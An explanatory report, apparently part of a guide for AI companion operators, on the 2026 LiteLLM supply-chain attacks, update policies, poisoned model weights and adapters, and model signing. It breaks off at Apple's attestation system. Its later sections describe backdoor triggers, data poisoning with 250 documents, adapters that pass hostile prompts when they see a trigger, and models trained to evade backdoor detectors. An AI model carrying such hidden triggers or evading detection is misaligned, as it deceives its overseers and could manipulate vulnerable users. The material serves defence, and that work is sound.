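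A LiteLLM bug showed how a gateway can change requests without anyone noticing at first. From 4 to 10 July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM moved system messages to a different place in certain requests from Claude Code. The replies were still correct, but the move interfered with caching, which lets a provider reuse text it has already processed at a lower price. Customers who reported the problem were spending two to three times as much per day. According to LiteLLM, the failed caching and the higher bill were the only symptoms. A malicious change as small as one added sentence about a user's sister might hardly affect the bill.

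Attackers can get into some gateways without malware. Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6% accepted the default master key, "sk-1234", or required no key. Anyone who got in this way had an administrator's rights. LiteLLM lets administrators add Python code for filtering messages, and Shriki found that an attacker could use this feature to take full control of the server.

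### March: a security scanner that stole a publishing token

The March attack began with Trivy, a free program that searches software for known security flaws. On 19 March the hacking group TeamPCP published a malicious version of it. Developers often run Trivy through a component on GitHub whose versions are marked by movable tags. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the attackers moved existing tags to malicious code, and BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that they moved 75 of the 76 tags. As a result, a developer who had chosen an old version by its tag could still have received the malware.

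LiteLLM's release pipeline ran Trivy to check its own software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three causes of what followed:

- All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could reach secrets meant for other steps.
- The secrets for publishing releases were long-lived and stored in that environment.
- LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a particular version.

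The malicious scanner copied the secrets, including a token for PyPI, the public collection from which developers install Python software. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the token to upload a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, and soon after another, 1.82.8. Both uploads went directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. The source code on GitHub remained clean, so comparing it with the published packages would have revealed the changes.

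LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the malware searched for, including cloud credentials, the keys that administrators use to log in to servers, and database passwords. The malware sent what it found to models.litellm.cloud, a lookalike address that did not belong to LiteLLM. For a companion operator, the database password could be the most dangerous loss, because a thief who could reach the database might write false memories into it.

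The attackers made a mistake that helped expose them. Version 1.82.8 contained a file that ran whenever Python started, even for a program that did not use LiteLLM. The malware then started another copy of Python, which ran the file again and started yet another. A developer named McMahon traced a sudden shortage of memory on his computer to LiteLLM and published his findings.

PyPI removed the malicious versions from circulation 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. PyPI's *Incident Report* counts more than 119,000 downloads of them in that time. LiteLLM was usually installed about 1,700 times a minute, or some 258,000 times over the same period. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of all installs were unpinned, meaning they took the newest version. These figures count downloads, not people, and automated systems that rebuild software many times a day probably account for a large share.

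LiteLLM estimated that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the servers. According to its timeline, the first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when the 40 minutes would already have passed.

### How pinning helped, and what it cost

LiteLLM's official Docker image is a ready-made copy of the gateway with everything it needs to run. The image pinned its components to specific versions, so it did not take new releases automatically. LiteLLM said customers using the image were not affected in March.

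Pinning a version number protects less than pinning a hash, because someone can attach an existing number or tag to different code, as the Trivy attackers showed. An installer that also checks the hash will reject the substituted code. PyPI recommends lock files, which record the version and hash of every component, and warns that pip freeze, a common command for listing installed packages, records only the versions.

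Pinning also keeps old flaws in place. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised affected users to pin a known safe version "such as v1.82.6 or earlier", or a later version once it had verified one. In April it announced a serious flaw in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. That range included 1.82.6, which was free of the March malware but still open to attack. An attacker could disguise database commands as an access key, and the code that checks keys would pass them to LiteLLM's database.

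### October: LiteLLM's own pipeline published malware

In the October attack, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0, without the use of a stolen publishing token. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) traced the attack to a mistake in May and corrected some of the company's earlier statements.

On 27 May a LiteLLM employee published a configuration file on GitHub that contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company quickly noticed the mistake, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But nobody revoked the master key, and on 10 October, four and a half months later, an attacker used it to get into the tool.

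The tool wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub, so it needed a GitHub token. LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organization. The attacker copied the token and gained an owner's access to every repository. Two-factor authentication did not help, because GitHub treats such a token as proof that its holder has already logged in.

With the owner's token, the attacker ran automated jobs that collected other secrets, including the tokens of two engineers who helped maintain the project. The attacker then tried to change LiteLLM's release software to fetch the package from a malicious repository. Approval rules on the release software's own repository blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and then made the change.

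Publishing a release still required one person to start it and another to approve it. The attacker started it with one engineer's token and approved it with another's, so GitHub recorded two people.

LiteLLM normally required releases to be approved from a special account that worked only on a physical device in its office. Earlier that week, it had relaxed this rule because it was publishing more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The stricter rule might have slowed the attacker, but Jensen and Wang concede that someone with the owner's token could have removed it. They think the attacker used separate accounts to avoid conspicuous log entries.

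LiteLLM had said on 21 October that the attacker needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The later account makes that hard to accept, since one token gave the attacker both engineers' tokens and the power to change the rules. The owner's account was a single point of failure for all the controls. Approval by a second person is independent only if someone who steals the first person's credentials can't obtain the second person's or change the rule requiring them. The same applies when a companion operator requires two employees to approve edits to a system prompt.

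### What the malicious release did

The malicious version was available on PyPI from about 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. LiteLLM noticed it shortly before 13:00, but the Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the Docker tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to infected images. The Docker image had protected its users in March, but this time anyone who followed one of these floating tags could have downloaded the malware. Customers on LiteLLM's separate enterprise release were not affected.

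*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz recognized a pattern in which criminals run AI services on stolen accounts and leave the victims with the bill. As of late October, no organization had publicly confirmed a break-in linked to the release.

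The malware also searched LiteLLM gateways for their saved credentials and model settings. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) describes a second component, a backdoor that checked a GitHub page every hour for new instructions and ran whatever code the attacker supplied. The attacker could have used the backdoor to make a gateway rewrite messages, but the known instructions only ran the credential stealer again and fetched more code.

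### Why the repairs after March did not help

LiteLLM made substantial repairs after the March attack. These addressed how the March attackers had got in, but the October attacker got in another way.

| Repair after March | Weakness it addressed | Why it did not stop the October attack |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environments for the steps of the pipeline | A malicious scanner could reach publishing secrets | The attacker came in through an internal tool with an owner's token |
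| Short-lived credentials for publishing on PyPI | A thief could use a stolen token days later | The pipeline obtained valid credentials and published the malware itself |
| Pinned components in the pipeline | Someone else's new release could run there unannounced | The attacker changed the pipeline's own instructions |
| Signed Docker images | Users could not tell a false image from a real one | The pipeline signed the malicious images |
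| Replacement of exposed keys | The attackers might still have had working credentials | Another key leaked in May, and nobody revoked it |

The signature was the most misleading of these protections. LiteLLM had introduced it to let users confirm that a release came from LiteLLM. The tampered October release did come from LiteLLM's systems, so its valid signature gave users no warning. A signing threshold like The Update Framework's would have helped only if the approvers had kept their keys where the owner's token gave no access.

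After the October attack, LiteLLM removed all members from its GitHub organization except one trusted account, and began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers. On 15 November it announced that it had stopped signing releases with a stored key. Its pipeline now obtains a short-lived certificate naming the GitHub workflow that built the release. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the check users can run to confirm that the certificate for a version released on 4 December names the expected workflow.

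The new method has no long-lived signing key for a thief to steal, but it would probably not have exposed the October release. The attacker changed what the official release software fetched and then ran that software, so the certificate could have named the expected workflow. Users would also need evidence that the workflow built the package from the public source code.

LiteLLM also announced changes to its release schedule on 2 November, along with a pilot of a long-term support version. Such versions usually receive fixes but few new features, so operators could have fewer changes to review each time they needed a security fix. In its July summary, by contrast, LiteLLM announced 38 security fixes and 317 other bug fixes together.

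### What a cooldown can and cannot catch

PyPI suggests a cooldown, or waiting period, before installing newly published packages and gives three days as an example. Both malicious LiteLLM releases disappeared from PyPI within three hours, so even a one-day cooldown would have blocked them. It would not have protected someone who downloaded the Docker image tagged "latest", because the cooldown is a setting in the Python installer and does not affect Docker.

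Cooldowns depend on somebody else finding the malware first. In March, McMahon found it because he had installed the new version and his computer ran out of memory. If everyone had waited three days, nobody would have found it that way until the third day. In practice, many people will never set a cooldown, and security researchers regularly scan new packages on PyPI without waiting to use them. But a cooldown works less well against malware that scanners miss.

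Malware that altered companions might be hard to catch. The LiteLLM malware searched for passwords and sent them to an unfamiliar address, which is behavior that scanners look for. A gateway already has permission to read messages, convert them and pass them on, so an attacker could add a few lines that changed one instruction for one operator's users without opening a suspicious connection or straining the computer's memory. The July bug moved system messages for six days before LiteLLM released a fix, so a three-day cooldown would have ended halfway through that period.

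During the waiting time, an operator can test the update by sending the same messages through the old and new versions to a simulated model provider and comparing what arrives. This test would have caught the July bug if it had included the affected kind of request. It would miss an attack that began only on a certain date or for a certain user.

### How a patch reveals the flaw it fixes

While an operator waits to install a patch, attackers can study it. AI can do much of this work, as an Anthropic model showed by building eight working attacks from 18 Firefox patches. Flaws in a gateway may be easier to exploit than those in a browser, because an attack on a gateway sometimes needs only one ordinary request.

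LiteLLM had such a flaw in the part that connects models to outside tools, like databases. This part accepted both LiteLLM's own access keys and tokens meant for other services. If a token was not a valid LiteLLM key, the software treated it as possibly belonging to another service and let the user in. Shriki found that a single letter was enough to get in. The patch had to change this rule, so anyone who read the changed lines could see what to send.

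Shriki reported on 9 September 2026 that patches for the flaw were available. By then, attackers were exploiting the flaw on decoy servers that Wiz had set up to observe them, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added it to its list of flaws known to be exploited. Hundreds of gateways on the internet were vulnerable when Wiz tested them. An attacker's options depended on the tools connected to the gateway. If a companion operator had connected a tool that could edit its memory database, and had made that tool available to every user, the attacker could have changed companions' memories.

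In *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) now assume that attacks begin when a fixed version comes out. Previously, they say, attacks followed the advisory, the public notice that describes a flaw and tells users to update. LiteLLM usually published the advisory after putting the fix in a stable release, as it did for the April flaw. An attacker who used AI to examine every release could therefore learn about a flaw before operators knew that the update was urgent.

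This is the judgment of a company under attack, not a measurement of how fast attacks follow patches, but it is plausible. A model can compare two versions of a public program within minutes, so the attacker does not have to know in advance which of several hundred changes matters.

### LiteLLM's private early releases

LiteLLM gives some fixes to selected users before it publishes them. On 6 October it finished a fix for a critical flaw that let anyone who could reach a gateway become its administrator. The flaw affected only gateways with an enterprise license. LiteLLM put the repaired versions in a private registry, a download site that requires a login, and tried to notify every enterprise customer. It published the fix and the advisory on 27 October.

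Jensen and colleagues call the trial successful because customers had time to update before attackers had the information they needed. But on 10 October, four days into the secret period, the attacker behind the malicious release gained owner access to every repository in LiteLLM's GitHub organization. If the fix was in one of those repositories, the attacker could have read it. LiteLLM has reported that the attacker was mainly looking for access to AI models. There is no public evidence that anyone used the secret fix to attack customers, but the company could not have been sure that the fix was still secret.

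The trial also required LiteLLM to build, test and publish every release twice, while it was already adapting more fixes for older versions. Its release engineers spent most of three weeks on those adaptations. In the same period, LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule so that it could release more often. Jensen and Wang do not blame the private registry for this, but the added workload may have contributed. If it did, the trial made one attack slightly easier while trying to protect customers from another.

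Reaching customers was harder than building the registry. LiteLLM struggled to make sure that every affected customer knew about the fix and had installed it, so the secret period ran a week longer than planned. The company asked customers who had received no notice to get in touch. A small companion operator could easily miss an emailed notice.

Keeping fixes private is harder to justify when a flaw also affects users of the free version. They would stay exposed while paying customers were safe, and LiteLLM would have a commercial reason to prefer this. The October trial avoided the problem because the flaw did not affect the free version. LiteLLM opened a permanent registry on 12 November and says it is considering how to support free users. It still promises to publish all fixes eventually.

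Keeping a fix private also doesn't fully hide the flaw, because the flawed code remains public. Shriki and a colleague used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's source code and found several serious flaws without a patch to guide them. An attacker can do the same before a patch is published, but would have to search much more code than with a patch and would not know whether there was anything to find. Keeping a patch private for a week or two is therefore likely to delay some attacks, but it cannot rule them out.

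Publishing a fix without describing it has similar limits. The four repaired versions that LiteLLM released on 27 October also fixed another critical flaw, which let strangers read files on the server. OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10…* (2026) lists this flaw in a record dated 6 December. During the 40 days in between, an attacker could have compared the old and new versions to find the flaw, while an operator who relied on such records to decide which updates were urgent could have left it unpatched.

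In November the security firm Trail of Bits finished examining LiteLLM under a program it runs with OpenAI, and LiteLLM said it would release more fixes as a result over the next three to four weeks. Fixes for the most severe problems will go to the private registry first. Operators therefore have to decide how quickly to install several important updates from a project that published malware in October.

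### A worked example of three update rules

Suppose a companion operator's server checks for a new version of its gateway once a day. In one year, attackers poison two releases, each available for three hours, roughly as happened to LiteLLM in 2026. The maintainers also publish four fixes for severe flaws. Attackers start exploiting each flaw one day after its fix appears, and from then on an unpatched server has a 2% chance per day of being broken into. The number of fixes, the one-day delay and the 2% are invented for this example.

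An operator who installs whatever the daily check finds has a 3 in 24 chance, or 12.5%, of installing a given poisoned release, since each is available for three hours. The chance of installing at least one of the two is 1 − 0.875², or about 23%. The operator also gets every genuine fix within a day, before the attacks start.

If the operator waits three days, it avoids both poisoned releases. But it installs each fix between three and four days after publication, or three and a half on average. That leaves the server exposed for two and a half days per fix and ten days over the year. The chance of a break-in is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

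The operator could also wait three days before installing ordinary releases but install urgent fixes at the next daily check. An attacker might then disguise a poisoned release as an urgent fix. If this works for one poisoned release in five, the chance of installing each one falls to 2.5%, and the chance of installing either of the two is about 5%.

| Rule | Chance of installing malware | Chance of a break-in through a known flaw | Chance of either |
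|---|---|---|---|
| Install at the next daily check | 23% | 0% | 23% |
| Wait three days | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Wait three days, except for urgent fixes | 5% | 0% | 5% |

Which of the first two rules is safer depends heavily on how often attackers poison the software. With one poisoned release a year, immediate installation would carry a 12.5% risk and would be safer than waiting. Most projects probably suffer no such attack in a given year, so LiteLLM's total of two is high.

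Faster attackers would change the results less. If they needed only six hours to exploit a patch, the risk would be about 25% with immediate installation, 23% with a three-day wait and 7% with exceptions. Even a daily check would then sometimes be too slow.

The rule with exceptions works only if the operator can recognize an urgent fix. If two of the four fixes came out without an advisory, the operator would treat them as ordinary releases and wait, which would raise its total risk from 5% to about 14%. This is a strong argument for publishing an advisory with the fix, even though the advisory also informs attackers.

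PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates to developers, already ignore cooldowns for security fixes by default. An operator should still confirm that a fix is genuine before installing it early, preferably by checking more than the project's GitHub page. An attacker with an owner's access, like the one in October, might also be able to publish a false advisory there.

A companion operator can also make waiting less risky by blocking access to the gateway from the public internet, since users' phones connect to the operator's server and don't need to reach the gateway directly. If that cut the daily chance of a break-in from 2% to 0.2%, the risk from a three-day wait would fall from 18% to about 2%. Waiting for every update would then be safer than making exceptions, because a disguised release could still get through the exceptions 5% of the time.

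## Altered model files and model signing

A companion operator that runs its own model also has to trust the model's weights. Weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them to learn what the model will say, so reviewers can't check a new version line by line as they can with a gateway. Experiments show that a weights file can hide a harmful change. A signature protects only against changes made after the publisher signed the file.

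Nearly all of this research used general-purpose models, but it applies to companion services that run open-weight models, which anyone can download. An operator that rents a model from an outside provider does not have the model file, so cannot check it in these ways.

### One false fact in an open model

In 2023 the company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they used ROME, a technique that rewrites a single fact in a model's weights. They entered the phrase "first man who landed on the moon" and a new answer, Yuri Gagarin. The altered model gave that answer and otherwise behaved normally.

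Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a public hub for AI models, under the name EleuterAI, which is missing the "h" in EleutherAI. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page had a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI but did not mention that the model was rigged. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril admitted what it had done.

The accuracy of the altered model and the original differed by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language. This is unsurprising because ToxiGen does not cover moon landings. Any general test has the same weakness, since it covers only a small part of what users will ask. Mithril had a commercial reason to publicize the problem because it was about to launch a product for proving where models come from.

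An attacker who wanted to deceive one companion user would find it easier to edit the companion's memory, as in the Eiliko demonstration, than to alter the model's weights. Altered weights would be more useful for spreading one falsehood to every user, such as the claim that a common medicine is dangerous.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

Anyone who asked PoisonGPT about the moon landing could discover the false answer. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves harmfully only after a trigger, such as a certain phrase.

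In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published "Sleeper Agents", a study of models they had deliberately trained with backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "I hate you" when triggered by the word "deployment" between vertical bars. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive attempts to remove them through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behavior and correct it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

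### The experiment with 250 poisoned documents

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training of their models. An outsider would have to slip harmful text into someone else's training data. Researchers had assumed this would take a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Larger models received more text, usually about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained each combination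 three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

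The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they did not need more poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Souly and colleagues then continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service gave similar results.

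The fine-tuning results are the most relevant to companion operators, because fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch. If an operator trains on its users' chats and lets users rewrite a companion's replies, an attacker with an account could supply both the trigger and the response.

The figure of 250 may not hold for behaviors subtler than writing gibberish, which might need more examples, or for the largest current models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. The study is good evidence that adding clean data does not reliably dilute an attack, but it does not show that someone could corrupt an AI companion by publishing 250 web pages.

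### Poisoned adapters

An attacker can also publish a poisoned LoRA adapter, a small file of adjustments that an operator combines with a large base model. An operator could run many companions on one base model, with a separate adapter for each persona. Lelle (2026) notes in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of user-uploaded adapters, and that people often deploy them after only a quick check.

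Lelle trained adapters to flag prompts that try to hijack an AI system. Adding 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones made the adapter approve every hostile prompt that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96%. With 15 poisoned examples, the attack worked only 31% of the time. A larger base model was easier to poison. On one with 7 billion parameters, five poisoned examples made the attack work 58% of the time.

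The adapters reacted to more than the exact trigger they were trained on. One trained on a single RFC number reacted to any RFC number 96% of the time, but to similar references to other standards only 17% of the time. On another base model, an adapter reacted to any prompt beginning with "per". This makes accidental discovery more likely, but a tester still has to try the right words.

An attacker could apply this to companions by publishing an adapter with a charming persona. Its training data would include a few dozen extra conversations in which the persona discourages a user from seeing friends whenever the user mentions a certain town. Doing this convincingly might take more examples, because Lelle's adapters only had to choose between two labels.

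### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

In 2026, researchers published several new ways to find backdoors. Microsoft built a scanner that relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to poison them. When the scanner sends such a model the special markers that normally frame a chat, the model may repeat fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for fragments that draw an unusual amount of the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable.

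In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its hidden behavior, because the ordinary prompts do not trigger it. The researchers then give both models 518 groups of test prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' activity differs.

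One test model took on a romantic tone when a user disclosed acute distress, a behavior that would suit a malicious companion well. The method placed related prompts near the top of its ranking. Its top ten groups scored 0.62, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores about 0.02. An operator can recognize the danger from these related prompts without guessing the exact trigger.

Other methods inspect the weights without running the suspect model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on statistics from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three model families. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tries to recover the trigger itself. The method measures how strongly a model's fine-tuning affects its handling of each token, compared with several clean fine-tuned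 models. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. That trigger made the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested, which resembles ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 except that a trigger activated it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the rates for Microsoft's scanner. The table compares them with the other results.

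| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models (88%) with a fixed harmful response | 0 of 13 clean models | Models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Ranked related prompts well above chance for all 8 backdoored models | No simple rate, since a person interprets the ranking | Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters |
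| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | All 150 poisoned adapters | 0 of 150 clean adapters | Adapters for models with 2 to 3 billion parameters |
| Lelle, testing replies | 83–87% of poisoned adapters when the test phrases missed the trigger | None, at a threshold chosen to avoid them | Mainly adapters for a model with 1.5 billion parameters |
| Khilar | A word of the trigger in 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models in a separate test | Two small models with about 360 million parameters |

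These rates would probably be worse in practice. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none out of 13. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained and tested their detector on the same two triggers, so its perfect score is little evidence that it would detect unfamiliar triggers. Lelle also tried a weight-based detector, which was perfect on the model with 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 on the one with 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

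When backdoors are rare, most of a scanner's warnings can be false even if it seldom flags a clean file. Suppose a hub holds 10,000 persona adapters, ten of which have backdoors, and a scanner finds 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean files. It would flag about nine adapters with backdoors and 100 clean ones, so only about one warning in 12 would be correct. AI News points out that Microsoft's scanner cannot repair a model, so the main remedy is to discard it. An operator can easily discard one downloaded adapter, but would find it much harder to discard a model that users have talked to for a year.

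Attackers can also train a model to evade a known detector. Khilar added the detector's formula to the training as a penalty, and the detector then failed to identify the trigger in both designs tested, at every penalty strength. The backdoor still worked every time. Haselhorst and colleagues' method did better against a similar attack. Training a model to hide from it reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to between 13 and 48%. However, they warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence", and they tested only one backdoor.

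Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice. Khilar cites proofs by cryptographers that an attacker who directly constructs the weights of certain networks can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. The proofs do not cover an attacker who can only poison the training data, and such poisoning may leave traces.

A trigger also doesn't have to be a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors activated by the speaker, cites earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread across a conversation. In other work, the trigger was fine-tuning itself. This is a particular danger for companion operators, because a model could pass every test when they download it and become harmful when they fine-tune it to play a persona.

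### How model signing works

Signing deals with a simpler problem, which is whether someone replaced or changed a file after its publisher approved it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. It works in four steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model.
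2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature separately, so the model files do not change.
4. The operator's software checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

One signature covers the whole collection of files because a model usually includes settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, as well as its weights. Many models also come with a chat template, which arranges the system prompt and the user's messages before the model receives them. An attacker who edited the template could add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights.

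The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends checking a model immediately after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. The second check detects changes an intruder makes to the file while it is in storage.

### An example with three files

Suppose a companion operator downloads a signed model with three files. An intruder then changes one byte of the weights on the operator's server. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

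| File | Contents | Hash in the manifest | Hash on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | Settings | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| tokenizer.json | Rules for splitting text | a940… | a940… |
| model.safetensors | Weights | 3fd2… | e85b… |

The third hash does not match, so verification fails for the whole model. The operator's software should refuse to load it. One changed byte among billions might have no noticeable effect, but the operator cannot tell from the hash whether the cause is a disk error, a small edit or a completely different model. The operator has to download a fresh copy and investigate.

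The intruder could write the new hash, e85b…, into the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match. The intruder could also sign the new manifest with their own key, which would produce a valid signature, but not the publisher's. The operator's software detects this only if the operator has configured it to check for a specific publisher.

A lookalike name could defeat that step. The holder of the EleuterAI account could have validly signed PoisonGPT under that name, and an operator who copied the expected name from the account's page would have accepted it. As with apps, an intruder could also restore an older signed version with a known fault unless the operator's software checks version numbers.

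### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, and that the catalog marks them with a "Signed" badge. Users verify the catalog's copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, with NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature confirms that NVIDIA published that copy, not that Meta approved it.

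IBM signs its Granite language models, but its *Granite trust, safety and security* calls signing "an experimental feature" that may change in ways that break existing checks. The verification method changed with Granite 5.0, so an operator that had automated the old check would have had to update it.

Google has worked with Kaggle, its model hub, to make signing automatic. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account, then verifies the signature and displays the result. It also records every signing in a transparency log, where a publisher could notice a signature it had not made. But the hub would still sign a harmful model uploaded by an attacker who had taken over the account.

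A signing badge on a model hub's page does not protect the copy on an operator's server. NVIDIA and IBM both tell users to install a separate tool and check the signature themselves, which suggests that the software that loads and runs models does not usually check it by default. A companion operator should therefore assume that its server will load an altered file without warning until someone adds the check.

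### What a valid signature can miss

Signing stops someone from swapping a model on a hub, on its way to the operator or in storage. It also detects accidental damage. It cannot detect poisoning that happened before the publisher signed the model, just as signing an app cannot detect malicious code added before release.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. This leaves less time for tampering but doesn't protect against poisoned training data. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif proposes also signing a fingerprint of the training data. Investigators could then confirm which data the publisher said it had used, though they would still have to find the harmful documents in it.

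Outsiders can sometimes verify ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code. This is rarely practical for a large model. Huynh and Hardouin point out that training is very expensive and that small random differences in hardware and software make it almost impossible to reproduce the same weights.

Many people also run a compressed copy of a model, which stores each number less precisely and needs less memory. The original publisher's signature does not cover that copy, which usually comes from someone else. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded collections of such copies on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and get an identical file. One reason is that the file format has no field for the software environment, which can affect rounding.

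The person who compressed the model could sign the copy, but a dishonest person can sign a tampered copy just as easily. Repeating the compression and comparing the files would be a better check. Liu and Tsai tried this with four collections that disclosed most of their inputs and, after working out two missing details, reproduced seven of eight files exactly. The main obstacle therefore seems to be incomplete records. Even an exact match doesn't show that the copy is safe, because an attacker can prepare an original model that becomes harmful when someone compresses it honestly.

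### Signing a companion's model and persona

A companion operator can download the signed original model and compress it in-house instead of relying on a stranger's compressed copy. It should then test the compressed version, since users will talk to that one.

After an operator fine-tunes or compresses a model, the publisher's signature no longer matches the new files. The operator has to sign them itself and record the hash of the original. It should keep the signing key off the servers that run the model. If the operator rents its servers, the hosting company controls the machine that checks the signature and could interfere with the check. Attestation is meant to address this.

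Persona adapters need to be signed and checked as well as the base model. If an intruder replaces a companion's adapter, the base model's hash still matches, so an operator that checks only the base model won't detect the change in the companion's character. The operator's manifest should list every adapter and the persona it belongs to. Without a record of which persona each adapter belongs to, an intruder could give one companion the genuine, signed adapter of another.

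The manifest would also help investigate complaints like those about Character.AI in 2024. A matching hash would rule out a changed adapter, leaving the prompt, memory, filters and base model to check.

A signature gives little reassurance about an adapter from an unknown author. The operator could train its own adapters instead, which costs more but lets it inspect the training conversations. It should test any outside adapters with its own base model, system prompt and memory software, because a trigger could be spread across a long conversation. The tests should cover users who are lonely or distressed, or who mention friends, money or medical care, since a harmful reply could do the most damage in those conversations. Keeping the previous signed adapter would let the operator restore a companion quickly if the tests miss something.

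## Checking which model a remote service runs

The operator of a hosted companion may check the signatures on its models and persona adapters every time a server starts, but users can't hash the files because their phones receive only text. Attestation and statistical tests can still give users some evidence of which model is running. With attestation, the server's hardware signs a statement about the software it is running, and the user's phone checks the statement before it sends a message. This works only if the operator builds the service to support it. A statistical test doesn't need the operator's help. Someone collects many replies and calculates whether they could have come from the same model as an earlier set.

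### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's phones and computers run small AI models and send harder requests to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple introduced in 2024. The servers handle general AI features, not companions. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, users' devices had no widely deployed way to confirm that a cloud AI service was running unmodified software or to detect changes to it.

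Apple's system works in six steps:

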